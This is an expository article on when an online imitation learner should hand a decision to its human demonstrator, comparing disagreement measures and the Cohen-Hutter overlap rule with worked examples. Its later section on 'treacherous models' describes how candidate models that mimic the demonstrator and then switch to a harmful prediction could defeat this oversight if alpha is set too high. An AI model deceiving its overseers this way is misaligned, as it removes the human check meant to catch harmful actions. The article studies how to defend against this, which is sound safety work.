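# When the most probable models of a human disagree: rules for deciding when an imitator should ask

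## An imitator that can act or ask

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. Engineers use it when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify with a numerical reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must grasp objects. A person can demonstrate the grasp, but a reward that leads to good grasping can be hard to design. Researchers have used imitation learning to build self-driving cars, helicopter controllers and game-playing programs.

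The simplest imitators learn from a fixed set of recordings and then run alone. At each step, others can either act or ask the human to decide, so they need a rule for choosing between the two. An imitator that asks too often saves the human little work, and one that asks too rarely will sometimes act on a wrong prediction of what the human would do. One natural approach is to keep many candidate models of the human, track how well each has predicted the human's actions so far, and ask when the models with good records disagree about the current case. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as disagreement and how poor a model's record must be before the imitator can ignore it.

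### Models of a demonstrator

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) defines the setting precisely. At each time step, either the imitator or the human, called the *demonstrator*, picks an action, and the environment responds with an observation. The record of each step includes who picked the action. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action, based on everything that has happened so far. The demonstrator's behavior is a policy, though usually one that nobody could write down. The imitator tries to match this policy by choosing each action about as often as the demonstrator would in the same circumstances.

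When the imitator asks, it hands one step to the human demonstrator, whose choice takes effect in the world and gives the imitator one more piece of evidence about how the human chooses. Other designs separate these two effects. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes robots that collect an expert's labels for situations they have reached, robots that request help, and humans who take the controls when they see trouble.

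A *model* is one candidate policy that the imitator considers as a description of the demonstrator. Before any evidence arrives, each model has a positive *prior weight*, and these weights add up to one. There may be infinitely many models. The broadest example that Cohen and colleagues offer includes every computer program that computes a policy, and each extra bit of program length halves the prior weight. Each time the demonstrator answers a question, Bayes's rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model assigned to that answer, then rescales the weights so that they again add up to one. The updated weight is the model's *posterior weight*.

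Suppose an assistant books dinner for Ruth, who always eats at one of two restaurants, the Harbour or the Mill. The assistant has three models of her. Model A has a weight of 0.5 and gives the Harbour a probability of 0.9. Models B and C each have a weight of 0.25, and they give the Harbour probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. The assistant asks Ruth where she wants to eat, and she picks the Mill. It then multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the Mill, which yields 0.05 for A, 0.125 for B and 0.225 for C. These add up to 0.4, and dividing each by 0.4 gives new weights of 0.125, 0.3125 and 0.5625.

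| Model | Probability of the Harbour | Prior weight | After the Mill | After the Mill, then the Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.346 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.481 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.173 |

After two answers, the most probable model has changed from A to C and then to B, and all three are still possible. A model that had assigned the Mill zero probability would have dropped to zero probability itself on the first evening and stayed there.

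The weights change only when Ruth answers. In the formula of Cohen and colleagues, the product includes only the steps that the demonstrator decided. When the assistant books a table by itself, the booking comes from its own models, so it gives no evidence about Ruth. Even a complaint from her the next morning leaves the weights unchanged. The complaint enters the history as an observation, and each model may predict her differently from then on, but the formula does not score models on observations. If the imitator stops asking while a wrong model has the highest weight, that model keeps the highest weight at least until the imitator asks again.

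### What an answer can settle

Two assistants both give a 50 percent chance that Ruth will go to the Harbour tonight. The first puts all its weight on a model in which she decides by tossing a fair coin. The second gives equal weight to two models, one in which she always goes to the Harbour and one in which she always goes to the Mill. Their forecasts are identical, but a single answer from Ruth would rule out one of the second assistant's models, while the first assistant would learn nothing about how she chooses.

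Statisticians call uncertainty due to chance *aleatoric* and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge *epistemic*. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary removes the doubt about the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction can be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide immediately. It starts to matter once the agent can refuse, delay or gather information, and an imitator that can ask is such an agent.

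Now suppose the assistant is certain that Ruth picks at random, the Harbour 60 percent of the time and the Mill 40 percent. It cannot predict tonight's choice, but asking would teach it nothing more about how she chooses. It can choose at random with the same odds, and its bookings will follow the same pattern as hers. If it had to ask whenever it could not predict her choice, it would keep bothering Ruth forever.

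Reaching that certainty does take more than one question. Formal work on imitation, such as *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025), treats each answer as one random draw from the expert's policy, so a single answer is only weak evidence of the underlying probabilities. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. For each client, she decides four yes-or-no features (a Michelin star, say) at random, each with a probability of one third, two thirds or one. That makes 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 times per run on average. Clients need a recommendation at three steps in eight, so it referred roughly 4 percent of the recommendations to her. The agent's choices stayed just as random throughout, but the imitator asked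 less often as it learned the probabilities.

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on which models the imitator has. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which would be somewhat predictable to someone who knew the coin's full physical state, so some of what looked like chance would turn out to be ignorance. Similarly, Ruth may choose by the weather. If none of the assistant's models takes the weather into account, her choices will look random to the assistant no matter how many answers she gives.

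Epistemic uncertainty can remain after any amount of data of the wrong sort, as Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, so the common definition of it as the part that more data removes is misleading. In the construction, two models agree completely in one situation and contradict each other in another, and all the data come from the situation where they agree. Suppose two models of Ruth both predict a coin toss on ordinary evenings, but one predicts that she always spends her wedding anniversary at the Harbour and the other that she spends it at the Mill. A thousand ordinary evenings leave the models' weights unchanged, since both gave every answer the same probability. One answer on the anniversary shows which of the two is right. Young also covers the case in which the situation where the models disagree turns up now and then among the ordinary ones. The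 number of observations needed then grows in inverse proportion to how often it turns up.

An imitator's model can match the demonstrator for years and still be badly wrong about one rare occasion. Questions help if the imitator asks them when its models disagree.

### Actions that change what comes next

An imitator's mistakes, unlike a weather forecaster's, change the situations it faces next. A car that learned from careful drivers and drifts towards the edge of the road soon meets views that were missing from its training, and it steers worst there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier result by two of them. If a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it runs by itself. With an error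 rate of one in 10,000 and a run of 100 steps, the imitator can make up to one mistake on average, compared with 0.01 if its predictions were independent.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. Mistakes then grow only in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover from any single mistake with little further loss.

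Foster and colleagues later showed that an imitator can avoid T² growth even when it learns from recordings alone. This holds if its training penalises it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, and if the expert is deterministic and follows the same policy at every step. If the expert acts at random, T² growth can still be unavoidable unless some further condition, such as easy recovery, holds.

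In all of these results, the world restarts after each of many separate episodes, so a disaster ruins only one episode. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption. They point out that a driving program is in a restarting environment if it gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. Training in simulation helps only where the simulation is accurate enough, and they doubt that it could be for, say, a software company's sales representative, who deals with clients by email and can't restart a client relationship. Their imitator also has no separate training phase. It starts out ignorant in the real environment and hands nearly every decision to the human at first.

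*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of why a learner in such a world needs someone to ask. The learner has two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it has seen indicates which is which. Most learning algorithms would try both to find out, but here the first try has a 50% chance of leaving the learner with low reward forever. If the learner can ask a mentor to demonstrate the right action, it never has to try the wrong one.

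### Two reasons to ask

Because the human's time is limited, the imitator should ask the questions that teach it the most, so that it soon needs to ask few. Preventing harm is a different aim and can require different questions.

Suppose the assistant also pays Ruth's bills, and an invoice arrives. Models that hold 99.9 percent of the weight predict that she would pay it. Models with the remaining 0.1 percent predict that she would recognise a fraud and refuse. Her answer would teach the assistant very little, because it would almost certainly confirm what the assistant already believes. But if money sent to a fraudster can't be recovered, the question may be well worth a minute of her time. In the choice between the Harbour and the Mill, the weight is split evenly, so her answer would teach the assistant a great deal, even though either booking is harmless.

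The aims of matching the demonstrator and asking few questions only make sense together. As Cohen and colleagues observe, an imitator that always asked would match the demonstrator perfectly but trivially. Plaut and colleagues treat the number of questions and the shortfall against the mentor as separate objectives and require both to grow more slowly than time. A fixed uncertainty threshold does not reliably keep an imitator safe. In the experiments in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), robots with such thresholds asked too little when safety was at risk, and errors persisted as a result.

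Four rules for asking strike the balance in different places.

- **Overlap rule.** In the rule that Cohen and colleagues propose, the imitator takes the models with enough posterior weight, adds up over all actions the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and asks with whatever probability is missing from one.
- **Committee rule.** The imitator consults a few models, which it samples from the posterior or trains separately, and asks when they disagree, as in *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), where a learner may act only while the variance across its ensemble of neural networks stays small.
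- **Top-weight rule.** The imitator asks until its single most likely model holds more than a set share of the weight, whatever the models predict for the step at hand.
- **Margin rule.** In a proposal that Vanessa Kosoy sketched in the comments under a forum post by michaelcohen (2021), *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the imitator asks unless one answer outweighs the others by more than the weight that untrustworthy models could hold.

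## Measuring how far several policies disagree

A rule that asks when the models disagree needs a number for the disagreement, and researchers have several to choose from. The choice matters, because two measures can rank the same pair of evenings in opposite orders. Suppose the dinner assistant now has three models of Ruth:

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of the Harbour | Probability of the Mill |
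|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Models 1 and 2 make the same prediction for tonight, though they may differ about other evenings. Model 3 predicts that Ruth will almost certainly avoid the Harbour. Let wᵢ be the posterior weight of model i, and Pᵢ(a) the probability it gives to action a.

### From two policies to many

*Multi-Marginal Couplings for Metropolis-Hastings* (2026), a paper on sampling algorithms, defines the *total variation distance* between two distributions as the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. For Models 1 and 3 that event is dinner at the Harbour, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.59. Two formulas give the same number:

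TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)| = 1 − Σₐ min(P(a), Q(a))

The right-hand formula takes the lower of the two probabilities for each restaurant, 0.01 for the Harbour and 0.40 for the Mill. These add up to 0.41, and subtracting that from one gives 0.59.

With three or more models, there are several distances to combine. The largest distance between any two of the models is 0.59. Another option is to compare each model with the *mixture*, the weighted average of all the predictions:

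P̄(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ(a)

The mixture gives the Harbour a probability of 0.5941. Models 1 and 2 are each 0.0059 away from this value, and Model 3 is 0.5841 away. The weighted average of these distances is 0.0117, about one fiftieth of the largest distance between two models.

The overlap rule uses neither of these. It extends the right-hand formula to the *top set*, the models with enough posterior weight:

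1 − overlap = 1 − Σₐ minᵢ Pᵢ(a)

A model belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. Model 3 has 1% of the total weight, so it belongs to the top set when α is 0.005, and Cohen and colleagues' imitator would then ask Ruth with probability 0.59. When α is 0.05, only Models 1 and 2 remain. The lowest probabilities that either gives to each action are 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to one, so the imitator would not ask.

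Probability theorists call the overlap the *Doeblin coefficient* and use it to study how quickly a random process settles into its long-run behavior. Makur and Singh (2023), in *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures*, prove that one minus the coefficient behaves like a distance between any number of distributions. This quantity does not depend on the order of the distributions, is zero only when they are all identical, and satisfies an extended version of the triangle inequality. For two distributions, it equals the total variation distance.

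For more than two models, one minus the overlap is at least as large as the largest distance between any pair, and it can be much larger. Suppose there is a third restaurant, the Forge, and each of three models gives zero probability to a different restaurant and 0.5 to each of the other two. Any two of these models are 0.5 apart. But every restaurant gets zero probability from one of the models, so the overlap is zero and one minus the overlap is 1.

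Makur and Singh also study a version built on the highest probabilities. It takes the highest probability any model gives each action, adds these up, subtracts one, and divides by the number of models minus one. In the example with the Forge, this comes to 0.25, because the measure reaches 1 only when no two models give positive probability to the same action. The version built on the lowest probabilities is much stricter, since an action drops out of the overlap if even one model gives it zero probability. This suits an imitator that should avoid actions the demonstrator would never take.

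The measure can reach its maximum even when only one model disagrees with the rest. If all models are deterministic and one model in a top set of a hundred predicts a different action from the others, the value is 1, the same as when all hundred predict different actions. This doesn't matter to an imitator that only has to decide whether to ask, since it should ask in both cases, but the imitator can't use the value to choose which of the two questions is more urgent. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) describes a similar limit in information theory, where a coefficient of zero makes it hard to show how much information a noisy channel loses, and proposes a curve in place of the single number.

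### The smallest possible chance of a mismatch

One minus the overlap is also a probability, which a lottery with 100 tickets can illustrate. Each model has a list that assigns every ticket to a restaurant, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Models 1 and 2 each assign 60 tickets to the Harbour and 40 to the Mill, and Model 3 assigns one to the Harbour and 99 to the Mill. Someone draws a ticket and looks it up on all three lists. How often the lists match depends on which tickets each list assigns to each restaurant, and the models' probabilities determine only how many.

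The best arrangement gives Models 1 and 2 identical lists and puts Model 3's single Harbour ticket among their 60 Harbour tickets. All three lists then match on that ticket and on the 40 tickets that Models 1 and 2 assign to the Mill, 41 in total. No arrangement can produce more matches, because Model 3 has only one Harbour ticket and Model 1 has only 40 Mill tickets. The smallest possible chance that the three draws are not all the same is therefore 59 percent.

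Any such arrangement is a *coupling*, and one that makes the draws coincide as often as possible is a *maximal coupling*. The upper limit holds in general because a joint event cannot be more probable than any of its component events (*Context-Content Systems of Random Variables*, 2015). The chance that every model draws action a is therefore at most the lowest probability that any of them gives to a.

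A two-step procedure reaches this limit. With probability equal to the overlap, it draws one action from the part that all the distributions share and assigns it to every model. Otherwise, each model draws from what remains of its own distribution. Each model still draws every action with its original probability. In the second case, the draws can never all coincide, because each action has zero remaining probability under at least one model. *Multi-Marginal Couplings for Metropolis-Hastings* sets out the procedure for two distributions, and Makur and Singh prove the result for any finite number.

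In the maximal coupling, the chance that all models draw action a is minᵢ Pᵢ(a), which is also the probability that Cohen and colleagues' imitator takes action a by itself. The imitator therefore behaves as if it drew one ticket, looked it up on the list of every model in the top set, acted if all the lists gave the same action, and otherwise left the decision to Ruth. If only Models 1 and 2 are in the top set, their lists match on all 100 tickets, and the imitator does not ask.

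### Comparing actions drawn independently

A simpler test would let each model draw its own action independently and ask when the actions differ. The chance of a mismatch between two models is then

1 − Σₐ P(a) Q(a)

This formula counts randomness as disagreement. Two actions drawn from Model 1 differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, even though a model cannot disagree with itself. An action from Model 1 and one from Model 3 differ with probability 0.598, so the test barely distinguishes a serious conflict from no conflict.

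The problem gets worse when the imitator picks the two models at random according to their weights. With weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the two actions differ 48.2 percent of the time. With equal weights, they differ slightly less often, 48.1 percent of the time, although the dissenting model now has a third of the weight. An imitator that used this test would ask on about half of all evenings for as long as it ran.

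*Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) uses a coin with a 0.55 chance of heads as an example of uncertainty that more training cannot reduce. Two independent flips of that coin differ 49.5 percent of the time.

Subtracting the chance that two draws from the same model differ fixes the test. In the weighted example, that chance is 47.5 percent, averaging over models by weight, which leaves a difference of 0.007. With equal weights, the difference is 0.155. This difference equals the variance of the models' probabilities for each action, summed over the actions, so it is zero whenever the models agree. It is closely related to the variance across neural networks that *EnsembleDAgger* monitors. If every model is deterministic, two draws from the same model never differ, so the simple comparison works without the correction.

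### Counting votes

Another way to keep randomness out is to ignore it. Each model in a committee votes for the action it considers most probable, and the *vote entropy* measures how evenly the votes split. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) gives the formula, where v(a) is the number of votes for action a and C is the size of the committee:

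vote entropy = −Σₐ (v(a)/C) log (v(a)/C)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero when the vote is unanimous and one bit when the votes split evenly between two options. In Ruth's case, Models 1 and 2 vote for the Harbour and Model 3 votes for the Mill. If each model has one vote, the vote entropy is 0.918 bits. If the votes are weighted by the models' posterior weights, it falls to 0.081 bits.

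Vote entropy works well for the coin, since every well-trained model votes for heads and the entropy is zero. But a vote records only a model's most probable option. Two models that give the Harbour probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote, so the entropy is one bit, although they are only 0.02 apart in total variation. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.99 instead, both models vote for the Harbour and the entropy is zero, although they are 0.39 apart.

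Whether that loss matters depends on the learner's purpose. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan train classifiers, such as programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun or a verb. These classifiers output only their best guess, so Argamon-Engelson and Dagan treat extra data as useless when it would sharpen an estimate without changing the guess. But the difference between 0.60 and 0.99 matters for an imitator that tries to match how often Ruth goes to each restaurant. One of those models predicts that she will go to the Mill on two evenings in five, and the other on one evening in a hundred.

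### Average divergence and mutual information

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares whole distributions and gives extra weight to actions that one of them considers nearly impossible:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) log₂ (P(a)/Q(a))

It is the average strength of the evidence for P over Q, in bits, that an action drawn from P would provide. To get a single number for several models, take the divergence of each from the mixture and average by weight:

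I = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P̄) = H(P̄) − Σᵢ wᵢ H(Pᵢ)

Here H(P) = −Σₐ P(a) log₂ P(a) is the entropy of a distribution. Statisticians call this quantity the weighted *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) describes it both as an average divergence and as a difference of entropies. Melbourne, Talukdar and colleagues (2018), in *The Differential Entropy of Mixtures*, prove that it also equals the *mutual information* between the choice of model and the action, which is how much the imitator's uncertainty about which model is right should fall, on average, when the demonstrator answers.

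In the example, the mixture has an entropy of 0.9743 bits and the models' own entropies average 0.9620 bits, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.012 bits. The subtraction removes almost all of the uncertainty about where Ruth will eat, because that uncertainty is due to chance under every model. The imitator's uncertainty about which model is right is the entropy of the weights, 0.516 bits, and one answer would remove about a fortieth of it.

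If the three models count equally, the mutual information is 0.30 bits, about 24 times as much. Equal weights are natural in some applications. *DISCO* (2025), a method for testing AI models on a small number of questions, uses the equal-weight version to find the questions on which existing models differ most. It also explains that unequal weights can be handled by including several copies of the heavier models. The dinner assistant would then have a committee of a hundred models, in which 99 make the same prediction and one disagrees.

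In the committee of a hundred, Model 3 has a weight of only 0.01, which limits how much it can add to the total disagreement. The mixture gives an action at least wᵢ times the probability that model i gives it, so the divergence of model i from the mixture is at most log₂(1/wᵢ). For Model 3 this limit is 6.64 bits, or 0.066 bits after weighting, however extreme its prediction. If Model 3 put all its probability on a restaurant to which Models 1 and 2 gave zero probability, the total would be only 0.081 bits, even though a single answer would settle whether Model 3 was right.

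Hino and Eguchi (2022) note in *Active Learning by Query by Committee with Robust Divergences* that committee methods have traditionally used KL divergence. They propose replacing it with two related families of divergence and show that some divergences in these families are more robust, meaning that a small amount of contamination changes the result less. This is useful when a committee may contain a badly trained member. It could be harmful for a cautious imitator, because the model that disagrees with the rest may be the only accurate model of the demonstrator.

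### How mutual information and the overlap constrain each other

The two-step procedure behind the maximal coupling also limits how much an answer can teach. Suppose we send the name of the correct model over an unreliable line that loses it with probability equal to the overlap. If the name arrives, we draw an action from the part of that model's distribution that is not common to all the models. If it is lost, we draw from the common part. The action has exactly the distribution that the correct model predicts, so it can stand in for the demonstrator's answer.

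An answer produced in this way cannot contain more information about the model than what came out of the line. With probability equal to the overlap, that is nothing. The rest of the time, it is at most the full uncertainty about the model, H(w), which is the entropy of the weights. So

I ≤ (1 − overlap) × H(w)

The overlap and the weights must cover the same set of models, so if the overlap comes from the top set alone, the weights of the top set have to be rescaled to add up to one. Makur and Singh describe the overlap as the largest loss probability for which this simulation works. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) uses the same comparison with an *erasure channel*, the technical name for such a line, to explain how noise reduces mutual information.

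For Ruth's three models, the bound is 0.59 × 0.516 = 0.304 bits, about 25 times the true value. We can tighten it by counting models 1 and 2 as one model with a weight of 0.99, since they make the same prediction tonight and no answer tonight would favor one over the other. The entropy of the weights then drops to 0.081 bits and the bound to 0.048 bits.

Melbourne and colleagues prove a tighter bound. They replace one minus the overlap with the largest total variation distance between any model and the mixture of all the others. This distance is never greater than one minus the overlap, because a mixture gives each action at least the lowest probability that any of its models gives it. Both numbers are 0.59 for Ruth's three models. In the example with the Forge, where each of three equally weighted models rules out a different restaurant, the distance is half of one minus the overlap, so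 the bound falls from 1.58 bits to 0.79. The true value is 0.58.

So if the overlap is close to one, the mutual information must be small. The converse also holds, but its form depends on the smallest weight any model has in the mixture. To derive this, let dᵢ be the total variation distance between model i and the mixture.

1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that KL(Pᵢ‖P̄) ≥ (2/ln 2) dᵢ². Averaging by weight gives I ≥ (2/ln 2) Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ².
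2. The mixture's probabilities add up to one, so one minus the overlap equals Σₐ (P̄(a) − minᵢ Pᵢ(a)). For each action, the gap in brackets is the amount by which one model falls short of the mixture, so it is no greater than the shortfalls of all the models combined. Each model's shortfalls over all the actions add up to dᵢ. Hence 1 − overlap ≤ Σᵢ dᵢ.
3. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (Σᵢ dᵢ)² ≤ (Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ²) × (Σᵢ 1/wᵢ).

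Together these give

I ≥ (2/ln 2) × (1 − overlap)² / Σᵢ (1/wᵢ)

If Models 1 and 2 are treated as one model, the sum in the denominator is 1.01 + 100, with nearly all of it coming from Model 3. The bound is then 0.0099 bits, not far below the true value of 0.0122. As a dissenting model's weight shrinks, the denominator grows and the bound on the mutual information falls towards zero, even if the overlap does not change.

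When M models have equal weight, the denominator is M². For that case, *DISCO* proves an inequality of the same form that uses the sum of the highest probabilities instead of the overlap.

The bound also shows how low a threshold on mutual information would have to be to replace the overlap. A top set has at most 1/α members, each with a weight of at least α after rescaling, so the denominator is at most 1/α², which is 40,000 when α is 0.005. To guarantee through this bound that one minus the overlap is at most 0.1, the mutual information within the top set would have to be below about 0.0000007 bits. The bound is loose in many cases, so a higher threshold might often be enough, but the imitator would have to know which case it was in.

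### What happens to a light dissenter

| Measure | Weights 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total variation distance between two models | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| One minus the overlap, α = 0.005 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| One minus the overlap, α = 0.05 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Vote entropy, with votes counted by weight | 0.081 bits | 0.918 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.012 bits | 0.30 bits |
| Chance that two independently drawn actions differ | 0.482 | 0.481 |

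Weighted vote entropy, mutual information, the average distance from the mixture and the repaired version of the drawn-action test are all small when the dissenting model has little weight, because each averages over the models by weight. The choice of divergence inside the average matters little. If Model 3's weight were one in ten thousand and Model 1's weight rose to make up the difference, the mutual information would be about 0.00012 bits, a hundredth of its present value.

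An average can also be the same for a large disagreement with a low-weight model as for a small one between high-weight models. Suppose that on another evening the assistant has just two models, with equal weight, and they give the Harbour probabilities of 0.565 and 0.435. The mutual information is again 0.012 bits, so a threshold on it would treat this evening like the one with Model 3, although one minus the overlap is 0.13 on this evening and 0.59 on the other. The equal scores correctly measure how much the assistant would learn from an answer, but not how far the imitator could depart from what Ruth would do. If Model 3 is the accurate one, Ruth would go to the Harbour one time in a hundred, while an imitator that followed Model 1 would book it 60 times in a hundred.

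The largest distance and the overlap count a dissenting model's disagreement in full, however little weight the model has, so they need a cut-off. Without one, if the assistant's models included every computer program that computes a policy, then for every action some program of negligible weight would give it zero probability, and the imitator would always ask. With the cut-off, a model's weight affects the overlap only by determining whether the model is in the top set. The imitator asks with probability 0.59 while Model 3 holds at least a fraction α of the total weight, and this probability drops to zero once Model 3's share falls below α.

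## Asking whenever one well-weighted model dissents

Under the overlap rule, a single model in the top set can stop the imitator from acting alone, even if models with far more weight predict otherwise. In the forum post that presented the rule, michaelcohen summarised it as "ask for help when plausible stochastic models disagree about probabilities". The rule is designed to err towards asking because a wrong action may be impossible to undo.

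### The procedure

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues define builds its top set by going through its models from highest weight to lowest, keeping each one whose weight is at least α times the running total of weights. It stops at the first model that fails this test. Every later model would also fail, because the weights only get smaller while the total grows. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to that action, and asks with the remaining probability.

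The test admits at most 1/α models to the top set, or 200 when α is 0.005. The model at rank n is the lightest of the first n, so it holds at most 1/n of their combined weight and fails the test once 1/n is smaller than α. Finding the heaviest models among infinitely many programs is much harder than testing them. Cohen and colleagues note that the imitator's policy is computable if the models are programs that run in linear time, but computing it is still far from practical.

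Because the test compares each model only with those ranked at or above it, the top set can hold a small part of the total weight. If a thousand models have equal weight and α is 0.005, the imitator keeps an arbitrary 200 of them and ignores the other 800, which could easily include the true model. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend an α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy. In this example, α might be one in a million, which would keep all thousand models in the top set. In practice nobody knows the true policy, so the programmers have to estimate its prior weight.

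### Why the lowest probability

If the top set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the lowest probability that any model in the set gives an action is at most the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. The imitator therefore never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An imitator that sampled its actions from the mixture would have no such limit. For the invoice that Ruth might recognise as a fraud, suppose that one model holds the 0.1 percent of the weight that predicts a refusal. An imitator sampling from the mixture would pay with a probability of 0.999. With α at 0.0005, the top set includes the dissenting model, so the lowest probability is zero for both paying and refusing, and an imitator that uses the top set is certain to ask.

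Cohen and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that a rise in an event's chance from 1 percent to 2 percent is much less worrying than a rise from one in a billion to 1 percent. People already keep most truly devastating events below a 1 percent chance, so an event that is extremely unlikely when a human acts may be unlikely for a very good reason. Earlier theory of imitation assumes an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be, which hides the difference between the two cases. An imitator that underestimates every probability avoids making rare events common, but it has to ask more questions.

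The imitator does not ask about a random choice once the models in the top set agree on the odds, but randomness slows learning. If the demonstrator were deterministic, the imitator could discard every model that an answer contradicts, whereas a model that gives a random demonstrator's answer a small chance only loses weight, and the imitator has to wait until it has lost enough to leave the top set.

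The rule also handles a *treacherous model*, which predicts the demonstrator correctly until a chosen moment and then predicts something harmful. Because its record is perfect until then, it may well have more weight than any other model. In the comments under his post, michaelcohen pointed out that stopping a treacherous model takes only one question, not n, even if it has n times the weight of the true model. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it, so adding a model can only reduce the imitator's chance of taking a given action without asking. When the treacherous model changes its prediction, the true model's low probability for the harmful action still applies, and the imitator asks. According to michaelcohen, the most a treacherous model could then do is lower the probability of a chosen action, which would make other things the demonstrator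 might do slightly more likely.

Another commenter imagined many treacherous models that all imitate the true model until it drops out of the top set, and then all make the same harmful prediction. Since the models in the top set would agree, the imitator would act without asking. michaelcohen replied that this never happens if α is low enough, and that it happens soon if α is too high. On his account, the whole defence depends on α. With α at 0.005, 200 treacherous models that each outweigh the true model are enough to keep it out of the top set.

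### The travel agency

The simulated travel agency shows how cautious the rule is. Its clients track the recommendations they get, and a client quits if some other set of probabilities explains those recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's real preferences do. A client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one.

Cohen and colleagues set α to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, no client quit, and the imitator asked an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 questions per run. One client needs a recommendation at a quarter of the steps and the other two at a sixteenth each. At the remaining steps, every model predicts that the agent will do nothing, so the imitator never asks.

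If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, this α is more than eight orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true one. The posterior that Cohen and colleagues print for step 1,000 of one run shows the effect. For the second client, the agent's true probability of asking is 2/3 for vegetarian options, 1 for a Michelin star, 1/3 for unfamiliar local specialties, and 1 for a photogenic restaurant. The table shows the probability that different models give to recommending a photogenic restaurant with a star but without vegetarian options or local specialties.

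| Model (vegetarian, star, specialties, photogenic) | Weight relative to the true model | Probability of this recommendation | In the top set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3, 1, 1/3, 1 (true) | 1 | 0.222 | Yes |
| 1/3, 1, 1/3, 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.444 | Yes |
| 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.111 | Yes |
| 1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.296 | Yes |
| 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.074 | No |

A model with about a four-millionth of the true model's weight lowers the probability that the imitator makes this recommendation by itself to 0.111, half the true figure. The lowest probabilities for all the possible recommendations add up to 10/27. The imitator would therefore ask about this client the other 63 percent of the time, even though the true model already has more than 200,000 times the weight of its nearest rival on her preferences.

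The same posterior determines how long the imitator must keep asking. Each time the agent requests a star, a model that gives stars a probability of 2/3 loses a third of its weight relative to the true one. By step 1,000 the agent has answered 44 questions about this client, and 80 such answers would push that model out of the top set. Separating probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 takes longer. Each answer either doubles or halves the odds in favor of the true value, for an average net gain of one doubling every three answers. The odds need 47 doublings to pass 10¹⁴, which takes about 141 answers. Three clients would therefore require about 423 questions, not far below the 487 that Cohen and colleagues observed. The difference is probably because each client has several features, and the imitator keeps asking until the slowest one is settled.

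By this calculation, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so an α of 10⁻⁷ would roughly halve it. The theorems allow for much faster growth in the worst case. The simulation favors the rule, however, because the true agent is one of the models and every answer about a client gives information about all of that client's preferences. Cohen and colleagues also don't report testing a competing rule on the same clients, so the experiment can't show how many clients a less cautious imitator would have lost.

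### The pessimistic agent behind the rule

The idea of taking a minimum over well-weighted models came from a reinforcement learning agent, a system that learns to collect as much reward as it can, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent weighs models of the world, which predict the observation and reward that follow each action. It takes the models with the most posterior weight until together they hold more than a share β of the total. It then finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models gives each plan, and chooses the plan for which this value is highest. It can also hand a step to a mentor, who may be a human.

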